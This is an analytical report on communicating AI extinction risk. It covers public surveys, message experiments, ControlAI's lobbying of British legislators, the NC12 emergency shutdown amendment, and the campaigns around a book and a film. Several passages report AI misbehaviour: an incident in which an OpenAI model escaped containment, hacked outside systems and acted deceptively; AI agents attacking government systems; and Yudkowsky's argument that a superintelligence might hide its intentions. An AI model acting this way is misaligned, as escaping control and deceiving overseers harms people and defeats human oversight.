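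Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this does not mean that the typical person's answer rose by 20 points. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their average rise was 12 points, compared with 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts did not have less room to raise theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the counterarguments,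 such as the idea that language models could understand human values better because they learn from human writing. This is a guess, since only two experts changed their estimate.

The audience was very unusual. People who attend a Wednesday evening talk about human extinction are already interested in the subject, and before the talk their typical estimate of the risk was about 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a nearly identical question, though it did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. About 70% of American voters had agreed with the 22-word statement in a poll that year.

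The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a persuasive sceptic. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If some of those 40 left because they were unconvinced, the real shift was smaller than measured. Soares had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the survey, and some people may have wanted to please him even in anonymous answers. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a month.

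A pilot study by Wilson appeared to find a much larger effect. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about AI catastrophes, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. But Wilson asked participants to report how their own views had changed, which invites people to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Kestin and Soares used a better method by asking the same question twice.

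### Three reasons people might not act

Neither the headline experiments nor the Harvard survey shows whether people who become more worried then demand anything. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction rarely lead people to demand anything. They wrote the paper for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. They think the risk of extinction is real, but they want campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons.

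Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to argue that people avoid thinking about death. The theory holds that a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing beliefs and reject the message. The evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect, although some of its supporters disputed the analysis. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, on average, took existential risk more seriously after reading about it instead of rejecting the message. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people want society to spend much more on preventing extinction.

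In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They explain that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made mass destruction familiar to its viewers. That may explain why the film did not seem abstract, but not why viewers could bear to think about so much death.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a different reason to expect inaction, based on an economic model. In the model, the risk of extinction makes people value the future less and invest less in it, including in prevention. If humanity has a 1% chance of ending each year, there is only a 37% chance that anyone will be around to enjoy a benefit due in 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 5% a year, the chance is 0.6%. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but this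 does not help against extinction. The model assumes that people accept the risk and calculate accordingly, so it is weak evidence about how real people respond to a warning.

The second psychological reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every six months, so that after a year it is four times as great. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount each year would predict a 16-fold increase after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers. The bias is well documented, even among educated people, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite no experiment showing that it makes people reject extinction warnings. It is also a problem only for warnings that depend on a growth curve, which the 22-word statement did not.

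The third reason is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The evidence for this is better, though indirect. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025. They rose around the time newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, which parents can imagine happening to their own child. The timing fits this explanation, but other AI news could have contributed to the rise.

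Readers may connect AI risk to ordinary life even when the harm described has not happened. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which people read several short stories about AI, most of them taken from news reports. The story they found most compelling was a fictional one about a particular person who fell victim to a nerve agent designed by AI.

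### Which messages people choose and which ones move them

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their argument on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so a typical message came up about three times per person. For each question, participants picked the most and least compelling messages. They therefore had to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them rate every message highly.

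Among the message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could change its score a lot. The mental-health theme, for example, would have scored about average without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The existential-risk messages may also have been poor examples of such warnings, and the people who wrote them already expected such warnings to fail.

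A bigger problem is that people are bad at predicting what will move them. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Ganga Shreedhar reports that people said they would prefer gentle, polite messages about climate change. But when she and her colleagues tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent instructions and pictures of floods worked better. However, The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a different climate experiment, with 31,324 Americans and 17 kinds of message, in which positive messages did better. The most effective message seems to depend on the audience, the medium and the action that researchers measure. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups raise a similar doubt about their winning theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that concern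 to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to show different people different AI harms and record whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. The lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

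This experiment is the strongest evidence against leading with extinction, because the researchers randomly assigned each person one harm to read about, and some people then took action. The top item on the index scores exactly 100, so the scores have probably been scaled to that item. A score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that environmental harm would prompt seven times as many people to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the researchers did not randomly assign anger, so it may not have caused the action. People who are already politically active may get angry more easily.

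The trial also suggests that polls of concern are a poor guide for campaigners. Job loss often comes first in such polls but ranked in the middle of the trial's index. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the most likely subject of protest. The trial gives little support to that inference, since environmental harm ranked first when participants were asked about action.

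The entrepreneur's post also compares two real campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

British focus groups suggest how fear of AI can turn into resignation. For Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, researchers repeatedly asked 48 people why each of their concerns mattered, and noted whether they thought institutions could still do anything about AI. People who talked about machines "outrunning us" also tended to express dread, exhaustion and resignation. Those who blamed the rich and powerful were more likely to demand action, perhaps because they could name someone who ought to behave differently. The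 researchers therefore advise campaigners to name who is responsible before describing the harm. However, the study was not a randomized experiment, so people who had already given up may just be more inclined to talk about unstoppable machines.

### The case for saying it plainly

Diffusion.Au also surveyed 2,911 British adults to test different arguments for Britain needing its own AI. Stressing dependence on American technology raised support by 10 percentage points, while mentioning competition with China raised it by only two. Diffusion.Au says the message about America also did better than one about existential risk. But the message about America raised support for developing more AI in Britain, which does nothing to slow down superintelligence and might speed it up.

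Concrete messages generally carry this danger. People who join a campaign because of a data centre's water use may be satisfied when the company builds it somewhere else. The entrepreneur responds with the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death led her father to campaign about harmful content on Instagram. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than her case, and ministers keep adding to it. The entrepreneur argues that laws about narrow AI harms could grow in the same way, because testing and incident reporting also help guard against extinction, but concedes that this overlap is the least proven claim in the post.

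Campaigners who say what they fear also have less to hide. Opponents already accuse people who warn about AI of concealing their real aims, and the accusation is partly true of a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills. Plain warnings may suit some audiences better than others, and the campaign group ControlAI has used them to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. If Hoes and Gilardi are right that extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harms, a campaign can warn about both.

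Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which the research firm played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who recorded their reactions moment by moment. In July 2026 the script supported its claims of catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The risks now seemed plausible, whereas in July they had sounded like science fiction.

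These were small focus groups without random assignment, and the August script had other changes, including an admission that the subject sounded like Hollywood. Still, the result suggests that campaigners can make the risk less abstract without changing the subject. Engagious recommends starting with present harms such as job losses, then describing the incident, and only then discussing catastrophe and regulation.

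Participants in July supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. Campaigners may not need to convince anyone about extinction to win support for measures like these. But the six did not include a halt to superintelligence, which voters seem much less likely to support unless they believe superintelligence could kill them.

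## ControlAI's briefings of members of parliament

In December 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began asking British legislators for meetings about the risk of extinction. At the time, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on that risk. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed ControlAI's own statement.

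These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The post discloses this conflict of interest and invites criticism. It concludes that ControlAI deserves more money, but gives enough detail for a sceptical reader to redo the calculations.

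### From cold contact to a bill

ControlAI describes its method as a funnel with five stages:

1. **Cold contact.** Staff approach legislators they have never met. They began with no contacts in parliament.
2. **Briefing.** An adviser meets the legislator, in person or online, and explains why superintelligence could end human life. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that staff do this "without mincing words" and that many legislators have never heard of the risk.
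3. **Sign-up.** The adviser asks the legislator to sign the campaign's statement.
4. **Public support.** ControlAI publishes supporters' names and encourages them to speak out.
5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters ask for debates, propose amendments or introduce bills. ControlAI helps with the drafting. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, it prepared a complete bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

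The group also gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives, and promotes it partly through sponsored videos. British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas about half of briefings produce one.

The statement is milder than the briefing. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to make the risk of extinction a priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Its signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for more than the party had already promised.

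Signatories therefore don't have to say that AI could kill everyone, only that eminent people have said so. They don't have to support a ban either, although the front page of ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for one.

### What the figures leave unclear

About three full-time advisers held more than 160 meetings. Of the 125 signatories, 93 were members of the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 were members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have limited powers.

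Over 16 months, signatories averaged 7.8 a month, or 2.6 a month for each adviser. For Westminster alone, the averages are 5.8 and 1.9. About 46 signatories were MPs, or 7% of the 650 members of the Commons.

ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of the legislators it briefed went on to sign. This rate excludes people who already supported the campaign and those who signed by email or before their meeting began. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. Unless there were many more meetings, over a third of the signatures came from people whom no briefing had persuaded. The constituents' emails explain a few of these, and colleagues may have recruited others.

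The rate also covers only legislators who agreed to meet. Miotti says that ControlAI contacted every legislator in Britain, so far more must have ignored or declined the invitation than accepted it. An MP who makes time to hear about extinction from AI is probably more open to the idea than one who doesn't reply, so ControlAI can't assume that half of the remaining MPs would sign if it met them.

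Recruitment may also have slowed. Miotti counts more than 110 supporters in the 14 months to the end of January 2026, or about eight a month. The campaign added at most 15 in the next three months, or about five a month. It still had "more than 125" at the end of July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026). Perhaps the most willing legislators signed first, or the advisers spent the spring on legislation.

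### Zero Hour and the Big Ask

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it among the fastest and most efficient they found. Some of the eight are hardly comparable. Greenpeace, for instance, collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The table shows three that sought support from members of parliament. The last two columns are calculated from the post's estimates of time and staff.

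| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Staff working on parliament | Signatories per month | Per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 246 | about 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | 87 | about 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask (2005–2008) | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, is the closest match to ControlAI. It won the support of 192 MPs and 54 members of the House of Lords. ControlAI recruited supporters about twice as fast, but it had more advisers, and its rate per adviser falls within Zero Hour's range. Without the devolved legislatures, where the count includes no Zero Hour signatories, ControlAI's rate per adviser is at the bottom of that range.

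But Zero Hour had a much easier subject. By 2020 Britain already had a Climate Change Act and a target of net zero emissions, and MPs had formally recognised a climate emergency. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters who could press their own MPs. ControlAI achieved similar results per adviser with an argument that most legislators had never heard, which is impressive, though not a record.

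The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up about seven MPs a month, compared with ControlAI's three. Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The campaign had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and a poll showing that 61% of the public agreed with it.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity, launched the Big Ask in May 2005, a campaign for a law requiring the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion, which is a formal statement of opinion. Parliament hardly ever debates these motions, so signing one commits an MP to little. But 18 months after the launch, the government announced a Climate Change Bill, which became law in November 2008.

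The Big Ask has the worst figure in the last column but achieved the most, so signatures per adviser are a poor measure of a campaign's chance of changing the law. Friends of the Earth had many voters behind it, and the public had broadly accepted climate change by 2005. ControlAI bypassed the public to save time, so its supporters in parliament have fewer constituents asking them to persist.

### Debates in the Lords and hearings in Canada

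The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction in January 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the debate on 29 January by asking whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI for its support, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones described the group's proposals, which include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

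Debates of this kind end without a vote, and the Lords discuss several subjects on most working days. PauseAI, as well as ControlAI, was involved in such debates. An MP who spoke about AI safety in a December 2025 debate thanked PauseAI for help with preparation (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The House of Commons held its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November 2026. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Welsh MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, would call for binding rules and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Lake cited a recent warning from a former Anthropic engineer and reports of AI systems hacking governments, so ControlAI's briefings were only one of several possible reasons for the debate.

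In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 legislators in nine months. Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses he lists include himself, David Krueger, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. All the witnesses he lists already shared ControlAI's concern. Hearings test the argument better when the committee also calls someone who rejects it.

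A group of Canadian MPs and senators from several parties has signed a stronger statement than the British one. It asks Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

### NC12, the emergency shutdown clause

ControlAI's most concrete result in Britain was a proposed amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put it forward on 18 March 2026 as new clause 12 (NC12). Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs sponsored it.

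NC12 would have let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
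- The result could plausibly be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centres would have to hold regular drills and install the equipment needed to obey such an order. An operator could challenge enforcement action in the High Court, which could award compensation. The government would also have to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligence.

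There is good evidence that ControlAI influenced this text. ControlAI advised on its drafting, and both NC12 and ControlAI's Canadian statement define superintelligence partly by its ability to "escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

However, the clause would have done little to prevent superintelligence. It applied only after an AI system had compromised a network. It also covered only systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. On a literal reading, that excludes a model that escapes during testing, as happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

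NC12 was one of more than a dozen new clauses before the Commons on 16 June. It did not make it into the bill. In a July PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel asked the Lords to take it up. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the Lords.

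The government rejected the "kill switch" proposal in September. A spokesperson argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed that such a switch would give Britain little protection from superintelligence built in America. The BBC said that the Lords could still pass the proposal but that it was unlikely to become law.

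On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could be more useful than a switch, because officials could examine a model before an emergency.

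ControlAI deserves only a small part of the credit for this amendment. The amendment is less similar to NC12 than to another proposal on the June list, which would have sent data about AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute. By October, AI agents had also attacked government systems in several countries, which gave ministers a reason to act regardless of any briefings.

### The promised AI bill

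Labour has not introduced the binding regulation it promised in 2024. In a written answer to the UK Parliament on 28 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*), a minister confirmed that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them.

That autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because its copyright law prevented companies from training the most advanced models there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this is different from a ban, because a company with enough money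 could buy licences.

Sobel introduced his own bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, supported it in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which ControlAI published. The government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. But it was exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

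Sobel announced his bill in July, so Jacob Coxon's resignation in September cannot have prompted it, though the resignation may have helped attract support. Sobel named the Hugging Face incident as one reason for acting and mentioned that he had joined ControlAI's coalition.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for comprehensive AI legislation in September, but to address threats to human rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). If Labour eventually keeps its promise of a bill, it will be hard to tell which of these groups persuaded it.

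### Cheap signatures and access to ministers

Critics say that signing takes a politician almost no effort or political risk. One of them looked up five randomly chosen signatories from the Commons and found that only Lake had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The others had either said nothing about AI or talked about deepfakes and data centres. The sample is very small, but it suggests that many signatories accept the warning without treating it as a high priority. The same critic pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion on the dangers of chatbots in February 2026, so a few dozen names on a statement critical of AI may not be unusual.

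Signatories' aims can also differ from ControlAI's. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as well as official recognition of the threat. ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence, and more British investment in advanced AI could work against that goal.

ControlAI's supporters can reply that some signatures led to action. Sobel, Lake and Clement-Jones all later used their positions in parliament to act on the issue, and the September letter asked for a ban, a far riskier demand than the original statement. But only about a quarter of the MPs on the list supported NC12, the campaign's main amendment, even if all 11 of its sponsors were signatories.

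Nearly two-thirds of the signatories are not MPs. Members of the devolved legislatures have no vote on national security, and the Lords can usually only delay or revise what the Commons decides. Peers do have some advantages, since they never face an election and many have held high office. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, is among ControlAI's supporters.

ControlAI's limited access to ministers is a more serious weakness. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

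This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in some ways. ControlAI chose to concentrate on ordinary members of parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and it also briefed the prime minister's office. Ministers have to meet companies about investment, data centres and public contracts, so many of the 530 meetings were probably not about safety rules. But the count leaves out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers.

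The imbalance matters because British governments control most of Parliament's time and usually have a majority in the Commons. A group that persuades 46 MPs can get a debate, but it needs ministers' support to get a law passed. Ministers rejected both NC12 and Sobel's bill.

### Whether legislators only lacked information

Miotti argues that politicians have done little about the risk of extinction from AI because of an "awareness gap". He thinks most of them have never heard the case for taking the risk seriously, and that many will act once someone explains it plainly. ControlAI's staff say that policy experts advised them to talk about current problems instead, because legislators would dismiss any mention of extinction.

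The campaign has shown that this advice was too pessimistic. Dozens of MPs and peers heard the plain version from strangers and signed a statement that mentions extinction, and none seems to have suffered for it.

ControlAI has not shown that plain warnings work better than softer ones, because it did not brief a comparable group of MPs about jobs or deepfakes and then ask them to support the same regulation. It could randomly assign MPs to the two versions, but its staff would probably object, since they consider it dishonest to talk about something else when they fear extinction. The statement MPs were asked to support is also fairly soft, because it attributes the warning about extinction to other people and calls for regulation the government had already promised. The campaign's experience therefore supports a plain briefing followed by a modest request.

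The September letter is better evidence that legislators will accept a bold demand. But it came after the Hugging Face incident and just after Coxon's warning, so its signatories had learned about the danger from the news as well as from ControlAI.

The government has taken its position despite being informed about the risks of AI. Ministers can consult their own AI Security Institute. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). He had promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. To change the minds of ministers who doubt that a British law can restrain American companies, ControlAI would have to convince them that a national ban could help bring about an international one, not just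 tell them again that superintelligence is dangerous.

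## A book, a film and paid online videos

ControlAI won over members of parliament through a series of meetings. Other campaigners, and ControlAI itself in its public work, wanted to warn millions of people. From September 2025 they tried a book, a documentary for cinemas, and online videos by creators they paid or trained. All three found an audience, but there is much less evidence about what these audiences thought or did afterwards.

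### The book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that the leading AI companies want to create systems that outperform people at every task, and that doing so would wipe out life on Earth.

Yudkowsky restates the reasoning in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until an AI system talks like a person, but nobody understands what those numbers will make the system do in a new situation. Engineers normally solve such problems by trial and error. But a system much smarter than its makers might hide its intentions until it could kill them, so they might get only one attempt. He therefore wants an international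 treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of supervised data centres.

The claim in the book's title depends largely on whether engineers can learn enough from failures in weaker systems to control stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects some methods that work on today's AI to fail on a superintelligence. That is plausible, but it does not show that all of them would fail, as the claim requires.

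*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a *New York Times* bestseller, but the newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared it to a Scientology manual. *The Guardian*'s David Shariatmadari found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. The reviewer for the trade magazine *Kirkus Reviews* (2025) found the case for elevated risk persuasive but doubted that world leaders would cooperate.

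Some readers who already worried about AI were disappointed by the book. One wrote in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would probably fail. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander pointed to a strength, "moral clarity". The institute had given him that answer when he once asked why he should fund it instead of more polished groups. He wrote that most people in AI safety are uncertain and confused. The book's title leaves out "might", which makes it easier to remember than their view but also commits the book to a claim that most worried researchers do not make.

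The best measurement of the effect of the book's message is the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, which found only a modest shift. Yudkowsky says that when the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a restriction on exporting AI chips. If his account is right, a private conversation produced that change, and the book may have helped only by leading them to consult him.

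### The film

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas on 27 March. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He first interviews people who expect AI to cause catastrophe, then, at his wife's urging, people who expect it to do enormous good. The heads of AI companies and critics of both groups also appear.

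Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, makes the film's political argument. He argues that companies and countries are in an arms race, and that each fears losing to the others. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race would change once the fear that everyone will lose becomes greater than the fear of losing to a rival. This message is more hopeful than the book's because it implies that people could agree to stop the race.

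Roher interviewed the linguist Emily Bender for the film, but in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) called it a vehicle for hype that naively presents predictions of doom and promises of paradise. They preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, a more historical documentary that opened at the same festival. They objected partly to the structure of Roher's film, because moving from doom to hope makes these look like the two main positions and makes people who think both sides exaggerate AI's powers look like a minor third group.

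The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but it is harder to establish how many people have seen the whole film. When the film came to Netflix and other streaming services in September, the Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it. That figure refers to the services' customers, most of whom will never watch the film.

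The center also gave viewers something to do afterwards, which *AI 2027* had not done for its readers. Its campaign page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, seven principles for laws and product design, and an invitation to join a "Human Movement". Nobody appears to have published a survey of viewers before and after the film, so it isn't clear how many took up the offer.

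### What *The Day After* achieved

Campaigners who put their hopes in a film often cite *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on the ABC network on 20 November 1983. A live discussion followed, with guests including Henry Kissinger and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Researchers disagreed about how much the film changed viewers. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University compared polls from just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak argued in 1985 that early reports of the film's failure were mistaken, because viewers had become more willing to take part in anti-nuclear activities. Both findings could be right. Hardly anyone favoured nuclear war before the film, so it could change few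 people's opinions on that question, but it could still make people think about the subject more and care enough to act.

President Reagan saw the film about six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that America had to do all it could to keep a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. An opponent of nuclear weapons would not have taken the film as a reason to keep a deterrent.

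In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The film may have contributed, but Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for years. He also received a disturbing Pentagon briefing on American war plans the same autumn the film aired, and later learned how badly a NATO exercise had frightened Moscow. The director, Nicholas Meyer, has said it is a popular myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film for his arms talks.

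*The AI Doc* lacks several of these advantages. Streaming spreads its audience over many months, so much of the country won't be talking about it at the same time. Many of its viewers also still have to decide whether superintelligence is possible, whereas viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons existed. The precedent does suggest that a film can matter without changing poll results if the right person sees it, though campaigners can't plan on that.

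### How creator funding works

Online video is cheaper than a film, and the creators already have an audience. A campaign group can pay an established creator to cover AI, give a grant to someone with a good idea, or train video makers who know little about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes all three approaches.

Groups pay to sponsor other creators' videos because those creators can reach far more viewers. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. 80,000 Hours reached even more people in 2025 with its video of *AI 2027*.

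Creators do not necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. Viewers who trust Green may hear ControlAI's warning from someone who doubts it, which is better for them than hearing it from a presenter who only repeats the sponsor's view.

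The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a grant scheme since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, according to the *Inquirer*. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* lists explainer videos, TikTok accounts and newsletters among the projects it might fund, and the institute is especially keen on creators who will cover AI safety regularly.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators in San Francisco. It chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants for its first eight-week course, which ran from January to March 2026. It advertised free flights, housing and meals, a stipend, and mentoring from established AI safety communicators. In return, at least 60% of what fellows made during the course had to concern AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction. The rest could be about anything. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses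 AI and work with an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

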